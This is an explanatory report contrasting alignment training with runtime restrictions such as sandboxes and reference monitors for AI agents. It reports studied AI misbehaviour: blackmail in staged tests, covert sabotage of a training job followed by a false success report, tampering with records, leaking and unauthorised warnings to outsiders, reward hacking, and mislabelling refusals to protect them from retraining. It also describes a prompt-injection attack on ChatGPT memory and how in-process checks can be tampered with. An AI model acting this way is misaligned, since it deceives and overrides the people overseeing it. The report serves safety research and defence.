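# Training-time alignment and runtime capability restriction as separate safety mechanisms for AI agents

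## What an AI agent is and the two ways to make it safe

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a command to run or a request to another program, receives the result, and chooses again until it judges the task finished. Agents write software, maintain servers, search the web and answer email. Their mistakes can therefore directly affect files, networks, money and people, whereas a chatbot's mistakes mostly do harm when somebody acts on them.

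Developers have two broad ways to make an agent safer. Training-time alignment is training meant to make the model try to do what its developers and users want. Runtime restriction limits which of the agent's proposed actions take effect while it runs. Employers similarly look for an honest bookkeeper and also require a second signature on large cheques. Training affects which actions the model proposes, while restriction acts later in the loop, on the proposed actions themselves. People tend to group the two together partly because both make losses rarer.

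### The agent loop

Suppose that a disk on one of a company's servers is nearly full. An administrator tells a maintenance agent to free up disk space on the servers before the nightly backup. The agent has one tool, a shell, through which it can run any command that the administrator's own account could run. Michael Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request of this kind, and the maintenance agent can follow the same steps:

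1. Instruction. An ordinary program around the model, the harness, assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the environment and the administrator's request. In Codex each message carries a role that indicates how much weight it should have, in the order system, developer, user, assistant.
2. Model. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which generates text in reply.
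3. Proposed action. The reply is either a closing message to the user or a tool call, meaning a request that the harness run something. The maintenance agent begins with a harmless one, a command that lists the largest directories.
4. Execution. The harness runs the command.
5. Result. The harness appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

The cycle repeats until the model outputs no more tool calls, and a single request can lead to hundreds of calls. After a few rounds, the maintenance agent finds a 400-gigabyte directory called `old_exports` that nobody has modified for fourteen months, and proposes deleting it.

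The model never touches the disk itself. It produces text, and a separate program runs the command in that text. Runtime restrictions act between steps 3 and 4, at the action boundary, which is the point where a proposed action would affect files, networks, money or people. The harness can block the command, or the operating system can reject it because the account lacks permission to delete that directory. Training affects step 2. It set the model's weights, the numbers that determine what text follows a given prompt, before the administrator typed anything.

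The request also defines a grant, which is the authority the administrator has given for the task. The grant clearly covers temporary files and expired logs. Whether it covers `old_exports` depends on what the directory contains. In the most important version of the example, the directory holds the only copy of the company's billing records, and no file the agent has read mentions this. Deleting it would be an honest mistake, a harmful action that comes from a false belief without a bad aim. The account's permissions go far beyond any reasonable reading of the grant, since the agent could use the same shell to delete the customer database.

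Clean-up requests do go wrong in roughly this way. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study that used innocent requests to draw unsafe behaviour out of computer-using agents, 100 cases (22.9%) came from wording about tidiness or clean-up that led to destructive deletion or a reset. Pressure on disk space was one trigger. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 207 reported incidents and exploits, 42% of the reports involve harm outside the project the agent was working on. One agent removed the entire toolchain while trying to fix a missing header. Both works collect failures, so they don't show how often ordinary clean-up requests end badly.

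### Motives and limits

The word "alignment" has several meanings in the field. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, proposed a narrow one in which an AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He describes this as "a statement about the motives of the assistant" and excludes knowledge and ability, so a better-informed assistant is a better assistant but no more aligned. The assistant only needs the general aim of doing what the operator wants, so it still counts as aligned if it guesses wrong about the particulars or overlooks a side effect. By this standard, a maintenance agent that deletes `old_exports` because it thinks the administrator would want it gone is aligned, but one that deletes log files to hide its own earlier failure is not.

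Christiano calls his definition extremely imprecise, and "motive" is one of the imprecise terms. He thinks it is a mistake to equate a system's motive with the objective its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to say that a person's incentive is to maximise it. If he is right, a developer who trains a model towards an aim cannot assume that the model now has that aim. He considers "what the operator wants" even more problematic than "trying". He accepts that a broader definition, which required the assistant to get the operator's wishes right, would be defensible. He prefers the narrow one because the broad one includes many subproblems that he considers less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

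A capability restriction limits what can happen, regardless of the agent's motives. If the agent's account can delete files only under a temporary folder, the agent can't delete `old_exports`, whether it is mistaken or malicious. "Capability" can mean either a skill or a power, and runtime restrictions remove powers while usually leaving skills intact. Without the permission, the maintenance agent can still write the correct delete command, but the command will fail on that directory.

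Christiano defines alignment in a way that separates it from capability restriction. He writes that the older "control problem" was about coping with an AI whose preferences might differ from its operator's. Alignment is one approach to that problem, and it aims to avoid the difference altogether. He explicitly excludes techniques such as putting the AI in a secure box, so under his definition an agent in a good enough box could be safe even if it were completely unaligned.

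*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) states that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary, because adequate safety measures might also control an unaligned system, though whether any measures are adequate for a highly capable system is disputed. This claim is about whether people keep command of the system, not about harm in general. A perfectly aligned maintenance agent will stop as soon as the administrator tells it to, but stopping won't restore a directory it deleted a minute earlier.

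### Bostrom's and Carlsmith's versions

Nick Bostrom drew this distinction before language-model agents existed, in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people. Capability control, in the words of the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 13*, means "avoiding bad outcomes through limiting what an AI can do". It includes boxing (limiting the system's contact with the outside world), incentive methods (arranging its surroundings so that it has reason to cooperate), stunting (restricting its faculties or its information) and tripwires (tests that trigger a shutdown if the system exceeds a set limit). Motivation selection tries to give the system benevolent or at least harmless motives. John Danaher's summary, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), covers four ways to do this: writing the right rules in directly, making the system content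 to act on a small scale, giving it a procedure for working out its own ethical standards, and starting with a mind whose motives are already good and making it more intelligent.

Some methods don't fit neatly into Bostrom's division between capability control and motivation selection. Domesticity, his term for the small-scale approach, resembles a limit but works through the system's motivation. A domesticated maintenance agent would stay in the temporary folder because it had no motivation to leave, not because it was boxed in and unable to. Danaher points out that this depends on the system's idea of a small and contained impact matching ours. In a companion post on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Danaher classifies incentive methods as capability control, as Bostrom does, but objects that they seem to overlap with motivation selection. The same post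 describes a form of stunting that restricts the data a system can process, for example to facts about peptide chemistry. Bostrom doubted that this would work, because a very intelligent system might infer a great deal from a narrow dataset. The closest current practice is filtering a model's training data, a capability limit that developers impose before the system runs.

In an essay series on how to solve the alignment problem, Joe Carlsmith uses a looser version of Bostrom's distinction. Motivation control means shaping an agent's motivations in desirable ways, and option control means shaping its options in desirable ways. The difference from Bostrom is partly one of degree. Carlsmith thinks the field has concentrated on two extremes, AI that people could trust with any options at all and safeguards that would hold against arbitrarily bad motives, and has neglected the approaches in between.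 Everyday safety relies on those intermediate approaches. Societies discourage crime by making it difficult and unlikely to succeed, and also by teaching children that it is wrong. Option control in this sense includes lowering an option's chance of success and making the honest alternative more attractive, as well as closing the option off. In a later essay, *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, he suggests that option control is most promising for systems that are not yet superintelligent.

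Carlsmith built this scheme for an agent that might seek power against its makers' wishes. Such an agent compares its best "rogue" option with its best well-behaved one, considering how much it wants what it could gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how bad failure would be. The maintenance agent makes no such comparison because it has no rogue plan. But in a footnote Carlsmith also breaks an agent's options into its capabilities, its environment and its world model, and this breakdown does apply. The world model is the picture of the situation that the agent uses to work out what it could do, and it includes the belief that `old_exports` is junk. On this analysis, a false belief is part of what determines the agent's options, so a developer could get its motivations exactly right without correcting the belief.

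### Two divisions that cross

When a safeguard acts and what it acts on are separate questions. This report has so far paired training with intentions and runtime with capabilities, because the best-known methods fall that way. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) sorts safeguards by when they act, into training, deployment, and monitoring after deployment, while Bostrom and Carlsmith sort them by what they act on. Combining training or runtime with intentions or capabilities gives four categories of safeguard.

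| | Acts on what the agent tries to do | Acts on what the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Preference training | Data filtering and unlearning |
| While the agent runs | System prompts and warnings | Sandboxes and permissions |

Preference training rewards a model for outputs that people, or a second model standing in for them, rate more highly. It is meant to make the model tend to act as its developers and users would like.

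Data filtering removes material from the training set so that the model never acquires a particular skill or piece of knowledge. Unlearning tries to remove it after training, using one set of examples to forget and another to retain. Both methods make most sense for dangerous knowledge that few users need. They offer little to the company with the full disk, because its agent must be able to delete files to free space, and the command that clears a temporary folder can also destroy the billing records.

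System prompts and warnings act at runtime, but they are still text that the model reads. Codex combines this kind of text with an enforced restriction. According to Bolin, the harness places a message near the start of the prompt that describes the sandbox, explains when to ask the user for permission, and lists the folders the agent may write to. The sandbox itself confines commands run through Codex's own shell tool. It would still do so without the message, but without the sandbox, those limits would depend on the model following the message. Tools that a user connects from outside servers do not run inside the sandbox and have to enforce their own guardrails.

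Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, tested how well agents obey written conditions. Their benchmark has 900 high-risk agent tasks, each with a stated safety or control condition and a behaviour that the agent should not complete. They ran the tasks on OpenClaw, an agent program, with GPT-5.2 as the model. The agent carried on along the forbidden path in 63% of tasks. This fell to 58% with safety-oriented skills from OpenClaw's public collection, and to 59% with a framework that managed the choice of skills more explicitly. Often the agent acknowledged the restriction, added some cautionary language and then kept working towards the prohibited goal. Li and colleagues describe agents treating control signals as conversational preferences. The tasks came from jailbreak and adversarial prompting techniques, so the percentages are a poor guide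 to how agents respond to an honest administrator's request, and newer models may do better. The results are evidence that the bottom-left cell is weak under adversarial prompting, but the experiment had no setting with full runtime control, so it did not test the strength of the bottom-right cell.

Sandboxes and permissions restrict what an agent can do at runtime. A sandbox is an enclosed environment in which commands can affect only certain files or network addresses. A permission is a system record of what an account is allowed to do. Neither depends on the model processing or following instructions.

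Some methods don't fit the grid well. Li and colleagues instead sort safeguards by whether they sit inside or outside the model, and they count adjusting a model's internal activations while it generates text as an inside safeguard. Like a system prompt, this method works on dispositions at runtime, but it doesn't use words. Refusal training is also hard to place. Developers use it to keep a model from doing certain things, but the trained model generally declines to do them and may still be able to.

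### Capability control as a goal of its own

*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) criticises developers for treating capability control as a by-product of alignment training. It argues that the two goals differ in kind. Alignment depends on context, because an answer that suits a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere. Attackers exploit this to get past refusal training by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control, the paper argues, should set hard limits that hold in every context. In the paper's example, a system should never give anyone detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal.

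Siddiqui and colleagues place capability control at three levels. The data level covers what goes into the training set. The learning level covers changes to the model's weights or internal representations, including preference training and unlearning. The system level covers whatever surrounds the deployed model: prompts, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of the model's written reasoning, and information-flow control, which labels data by how far it can be trusted and withholds sensitive tools when untrusted data has influenced the output. The first two levels belong to training, so "capability control" in this sense is much wider than runtime restriction. It also includes methods that the table above puts under intentions, such as preference training and system prompts. This overlap occurs because Siddiqui and colleagues classify methods by purpose, and one method can serve two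 purposes.

Each level can fail in a different way. Data filtering works only if developers find nearly all the data that gives rise to a capability, and a model may still reconstruct the capability from harmless facts. Changes to the weights mostly suppress a capability without removing it, and later fine-tuning can bring it back. Even unlearning, which is meant to remove the capability, seems to leave traces. System-level controls slow the agent down, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove them. Yet for agents with sensitive tools, Siddiqui and colleagues call the system level "a primary line of defense", because it is the only level where developers can sometimes get deterministic guarantees. An agent's misuse of a banking tool is catastrophic whatever the cause, but developers can limit the tool without knowing the cause, and the same reasoning applies to protecting `old_exports`.

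Siddiqui and colleagues argue that capability control is needed as a hard backstop even if a model follows instructions perfectly, because alignment depends on context and an attacker can fake the context. One could object that a model that falls for a fake context is not perfectly aligned. But on Christiano's definition it can be, because it has good motives and a false picture of its situation, which better motives would not correct. The argument therefore also applies when a well-motivated model misunderstands its situation without an attacker's involvement.

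The other objection is that knowledge in a large model is too diffuse for anyone to remove one dangerous part without damaging the rest. Siddiqui and colleagues concede that perfect removal is difficult, but argue that making a capability harder to reach still stops most realistic attackers. The objection is serious for the data and learning levels, but it hardly applies to a file permission, which removes no knowledge.

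They also conjecture that most of the "alignment tax", the loss of performance caused by safety training, comes from capability control and not from alignment. As evidence, they cite over-refusal, the tendency of some models to refuse harmless requests, which they attribute to safety guardrails. They acknowledge that the source of the loss is difficult to isolate, because current training pipelines thoroughly mix the two goals.

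From here on, the comparison is between preference training (the top-left cell) and sandboxes and permissions (the bottom-right cell), the methods agent developers most often mean by alignment and restriction. They differ in both timing and target, so when one stops a failure that the other lets through, either difference might be the cause. The bottom-left cell helps to tell which. For example, a line in the system prompt telling the maintenance agent never to delete important records takes effect at runtime, as a permission check does, but it will not protect `old_exports` if the agent is sure that the directory is unimportant.

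## How training shapes what an agent tries to do, and how this is checked

Preference training comes near the end of a longer process. A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. The result, a base model, can continue almost any text but has no settled tendency to help. Given the administrator's request to free up disk space, it might write a sensible command or three more similar requests, because both are plausible continuations. The later stages, which developers call post-training, narrow the range of continuations the model is likely to produce.

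### Demonstrations, comparisons and reward

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to reproduce examples of good conduct, still by predicting the next piece of text. People write these examples, or an earlier model generates them from instructions. For the maintenance agent, an example might contain a request, a command that lists the largest directories, the output, and a careful next step. The model learns what a good answer looks like, but not how much worse the alternatives are.

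Comparisons supply some of that information. The developer samples two outputs for the same prompt and asks a person which is better. One might delete `old_exports` at once, while the other lists its contents and asks the administrator. Most raters would probably choose the one that asks. Comparing two outputs takes less time than writing a good one, so a developer can collect many more comparisons than demonstrations.

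Nobody can rate every output during a long training run, so a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings. It takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a number, r(x, y). If the rater preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss for that comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to minimize the average loss. The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability that a rater prefers y₁. If both outputs score the same, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred output leads by two points, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by two points, the loss rises to 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. The reward model learns to score asking above deleting, but the loss does not mark deletion as forbidden.

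In the reinforcement learning stage, the main model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The reward model is reliable only for outputs similar to those that people compared. If the main model moves too far from them, it can settle on strange outputs that happen to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and training maximises the average of

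r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives output y to prompt x, π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over outputs, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If training has made an output 20 times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty for that output is about 0.3 points.

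In the best possible solution, each output's probability is proportional to π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the starting model deletes without asking in 30% of cases like this one and asks in the other 70%. If asking scores two points higher and β is 0.5, deletion without asking falls to about 0.8%. Over a thousand such choices, the agent would still delete about eight times without asking. This solution is the target of training, though real training only approximates it. The solution makes bad outputs rarer, but as long as scores are finite, it never removes an output that the starting model could produce.

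The whole sequence is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows its account of RLHF with a chapter on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which developers also train with verifiable rewards. An automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, then replaces the reward model. For the maintenance agent, the check could be whether the disk has enough free space at the end, and an agent that deleted the billing records to free up space would pass.

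### Training on written principles

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, starts from a written list of principles, whereas raters' comparisons leave the principles behind their choices unstated. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then replaces the raters, using the principles to choose between pairs of outputs, and the developer trains a reward model on those choices.

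OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) trains a model to reason about a specification before it answers. The developer puts the relevant rules in the prompt, collects answers whose written reasoning applies them, and keeps the ones that a judge model rates well. The developer then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on these prompts with the reasoning and answers that were kept, so the model has to learn to recall the rules itself. A maintenance agent trained this way might recall that it should confirm before any irreversible step, and stop to ask about `old_exports`.

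*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trains its Claude models on synthetic documents about Claude's "constitution", a long public statement of how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Anthropic also trains them on demonstrations of good answers to hard questions and in a varied set of reinforcement learning environments. The work began after Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in staged tests. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail mainly to the alignment data for Claude 4, nearly all of which was ordinary chat with no examples of an agent using tools.

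Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant turns down an unethical shortcut in situations like those used to test the model. In three staged tests that tempted the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these transcripts lowered it to about 1%.

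A different dataset did as well with 3 million tokens (pieces of text) as the larger set did with 85 million. In it, the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma but never faces the dilemma itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

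Among released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on staged temptations and had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Training on a test can make the test uninformative while doing little to improve behavior elsewhere.

OpenAI also publishes a rulebook, the Model Spec. Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini, according to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). Both the Model Spec and Claude's constitution try to prevent overeager action, where an agent takes unauthorised steps towards what it believes is a good end. This matters for agents with wide permissions. The Model Spec bars a model from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", and the constitution directs Claude to prefer the most cautious option, such as raising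 a concern or declining to continue.

### Why training produces a tendency

The reward is only a proxy for what the developer wants. For example, when Kutasov and colleagues filtered the transcripts using scores from their own RLHF preference model, the results were worse than with a judge model that looked for the bad action. They concluded that the preference model was poorly calibrated for agents facing such dilemmas.

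A proxy can also systematically reward the wrong behaviour. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the agent earns 1 point for success and loses 5 points for a caught violation. It succeeds in 60% of attempts when it follows the rule and 90% when it breaks the rule. If the monitor catches 5% of violations, breaking the rule earns 0.65 points on average and following it earns 0.60. Training will favour the violation unless the monitor catches more than 6% of violations.

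A better monitor helps, but Baum points out that more training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor. An agent may also learn to respect safety rules only in settings that resemble alignment training. Baum concludes that the training method has to change. Some others make the stronger claim that safe action cannot be trained into a model at all.

Baum's argument concerns incentives, not how often agents act on them. Some measured rates are high. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a finding by the independent evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of a task set called MirrorCode. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

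Training also covers few of the situations an agent will meet, and its effects outside them are hard to predict. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, many with deliberate flaws, and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. A narrow flaw in the data sometimes made a model worse in many unrelated ways. The researchers then asked strong models to predict from the data which failures would appear. On a test where guessing scores 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%. A forecaster Chen and colleagues built scored 69.7%, which is useful but far from enough to certify a dataset as safe.

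Other agents can change the situation too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If a company runs its maintenance agent in a team, testing the agent alone does not test the situation it will work in.

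The hardest problem is that different motives can produce the same good behaviour. A model that pursues what its developers intend and a model that pursues the grader's approval act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Both earn full reward, so training cannot distinguish them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish the two motives by changing what a model believes.

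Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The second set reversed this. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. For a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model, the copy trained on the first set broke the promise 87% of the time, and the copy trained on the second did so 9% of the time. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader had grown during training.

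These checkpoints came from a run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, and the percentages do not describe any released product. The experiment's design matters more than the rates, because the 9% alone would have suggested that the model was fairly honest. The two copies started with the same weights, and whether they did what they had said they would do depended on what they had learned about the grader.

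### Scenario tests

An alignment check is therefore informative only in situations where good and bad motives lead to different actions. The simplest such check is a scenario test, which places an agent in a staged situation with a tempting wrong option and counts how often the agent chooses it.

The best-known example, now mainly of historical interest, is a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which 16 models played Alex, an email agent at a fictional company. Alex's emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace Alex that afternoon. The prompts ruled out gentler options, so blackmail looked like the only way for Alex to protect its goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. No model did so in the control condition, where nobody threatened to replace Alex and its goal did not conflict with the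 company's plans.

Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed anyone with the original prompt, but a small addition to the prompt raised its blackmail rate to 12%. Passing a scenario test is evidence about that scenario and very similar ones. The test also supplies the facts the agent needs. The agent, Alex, reads about the affair and the replacement in plain words and has no reason to doubt them. This makes a bad choice easier to interpret, but the test provides little evidence of how well the agent works out the facts for itself.

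Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Four open-weight models cheated in between 16.6% and 44.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

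Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's score, so small differences near the top could easily be due to chance. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for that, and it suggests that developers' training choices matter a great deal. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

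Gray Swan counts a run as cheating if the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One of Faisal's examples is close to the case of the full disk. An agent told to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. If the agent knew about the other team, its motive was at fault. If it believed the file was stale, the deletion was an honest mistake, although the missing report would still need explaining. The percentage of runs counted as cheating doesn't distinguish bad motives from honest mistakes.

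### Automated audits

Writing scenarios by hand is slow. In an automated audit, a second model plays the user, the colleagues and the computer system, adapts to what the agent does, and can run the same set-up many times. In the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues used one such open-source tool, Petri, to look for new failures. They ran each scenario 20 times per model, and GPT-5.5 classified every finished transcript by outcome.

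In one scenario, an agent at an AI company works on a project to remove a model's capacity for introspection. It has objected on welfare grounds, and the project lead has overruled it. In the first transcript that Lynch and colleagues present, the agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, planted a file of zeros where the training job would look for its settings. The job ran normally but changed nothing, and the agent reported success. It admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions.

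In a second scenario, a founder closing down his company asks an agent to tidy the company's records, which means hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. A third scenario tests whether an agent inside an AI company leaks confidential material after finding signs that a published safety result is wrong. The table gives the number of runs out of 20 for six of the models.

| Model | Secret sabotage | Open but unauthorised change | Record tampering | Leak outside the company |
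|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

The order of the models changes from column to column. GPT-5.5 never sabotaged the project in secret but altered the founder's records in 13 runs, so avoiding one kind of failure is weak evidence that a model will avoid another. A zero is also weak evidence by itself, because no failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%. Lynch and colleagues warn against reading the rates as a ranking, since they deliberately searched for failures and tuned the sabotage scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

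Lynch and colleagues also try to establish why each failure happened, because an agent that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that notices it and continues anyway. In the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 usually seemed not to notice what it was helping with. In other runs it did notice, and either refused to help or acted against the founder. In one run, it used the founder's laptop to warn the investors after he had told it to stop. The researchers object to this too, partly because an agent could be wrong about its user's guilt. The same trained model therefore behaved in three different ways, depending in part on what it had understood.

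The judge model is a weak point in any audit. Lynch and colleagues gave models transcripts in which an AI refuses an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that transcripts with this label would be used to train the refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. Reversing the consequence in the prompt lowered the rate to 3.3%. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in 11.1% of calls in the first condition, though the transcripts featured concerns that Claude models tend to share. A stricter definition of compliance sharply reduced the errors. As in the experiment with the two copies of o3, changing one belief while holding the rest fixed revealed a motive that a single error rate would have hidden.

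Outside bodies also run such audits. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made more unauthorised attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. To see what the model would attempt by itself, AISI switched off the filters that normally block such activity. The test therefore measured the effect of training separately from that of runtime restriction.

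### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this can show a motive that isn't clear from the action. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in its reasoning that cancelling the job would alert the team and that it should "intervene subtly". Without that sentence, a reader might have mistaken the file of zeros for a fault in the cache.

A model's reasoning is much weaker evidence of its aims when it shows no sign of misconduct than when it does. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cybersecurity tests in which every model sometimes tried to cheat. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and sometimes they considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. When asked afterwards, they described their attempts as wrong less than half the time. AISI acknowledges that some may have misunderstood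 the rules, in which case their answers were honest but mistaken. Højmark and colleagues found a similar gap in two o3 checkpoints, which mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39–42%.

Reading the agent's reasoning comes closer than the other usual checks to exposing a mistaken belief, because the agent may write the belief down. The maintenance agent might note that nobody has modified `old_exports` for fourteen months and that it is probably left over from an old migration. A reviewer looking for bad intent would find none, and would catch the error only if they already knew about the billing records or checked `old_exports` themselves.

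### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They look for patterns that correspond to concepts, and can then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see how the model's behaviour changes. In principle, this could expose a motive that doesn't appear in the model's actions or written reasoning.

Its clearest use so far is in assessing the other checks. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and may not mention that it has noticed. Lynch and colleagues describe an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never blackmailed anyone in the original 2025 scenario. When researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test, it resorted to blackmail in about 7% of runs. Some of its good behaviour therefore depended on recognising the test. If the suppression worked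 as intended, the 93% of runs without blackmail are better evidence of good motives than the original perfect score.

The same methods might one day show that an agent believes `old_exports` is unimportant, but someone would still have to open the directory to find out whether that belief is correct.

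## How hard limits restrict what an agent can do

A hard limit is a restriction that fixed rules or missing permissions enforce regardless of the model's output or beliefs. For example, a missing file permission can protect `old_exports` without anyone examining the maintenance agent's beliefs about it.

### The model as an untrusted component

Operating systems routinely run programs that nobody has vetted. A program can request any file, but the operating system opens it only if the program's permissions cover it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, Gray Swan and several universities, proposes treating the model inside an agent the same way. The paper calls the model "untrusted", meaning that no security guarantee should depend on the model behaving well, whether or not it has bad aims. The guarantees should therefore hold against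 the model's own errors as well as attackers, although the paper's eleven case studies are all attacks.

The parts of the system that must work correctly are called the trusted computing base. For an agent, these include the host's operating system, the software that isolates the agent, the policy and the reference monitor. A user, administrator or developer sets the policy, which constrains actions and the movement of data. The reference monitor is a program that checks each proposed action against the policy and either allows or rejects it. If the monitor stops a prohibited action before it runs, the paper does not count that as a security violation, however bad the proposal was.

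A reference monitor must meet three requirements that long predate language models: complete mediation, tamper resistance and verifiability. Complete mediation means that every action that affects protected resources passes through the monitor. If the monitor checks the maintenance agent's shell commands but not its file-editing tool, the agent can still use that tool to empty `old_exports`.

Tamper resistance means that neither the agent nor anything it reads can alter the monitor or the policy. In one of the case studies, a web page or document could plant instructions in the "Memories" feature of ChatGPT's macOS app, which was meant to hold the user's own preferences. The app then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker's server, hidden in the address of an invisible image. In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) argue that an agent can always tamper with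 a check inside its own process, because an agent that can run Python code can replace a running Python guardrail. They want the check to run in a separate process, sit on the only path to the action, and deny everything if it fails. Their company, ARYA Labs, built such a monitor and tested it on a system that modifies its own code, where it refused all 704 attempts to change the protected core. The company also designed the adversary, so the result is weak evidence about attacks it did not think of.

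Verifiability means people can check that the monitor applies the policy correctly. This is easier when the monitor is small and follows fixed rules than when it is another language model.

The policy should follow the rule of least privilege, which means the agent gets only the permissions its task needs. Android applies this rule to phone apps, and it works fairly well because an app does a fixed set of things and its developer can list the permissions in advance. But an agent has no fixed task. The maintenance agent might free up disk space today and renew a certificate tomorrow, and the permissions it needs depend on what the administrator asks it to do each time.

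### Sandboxes and scoped credentials

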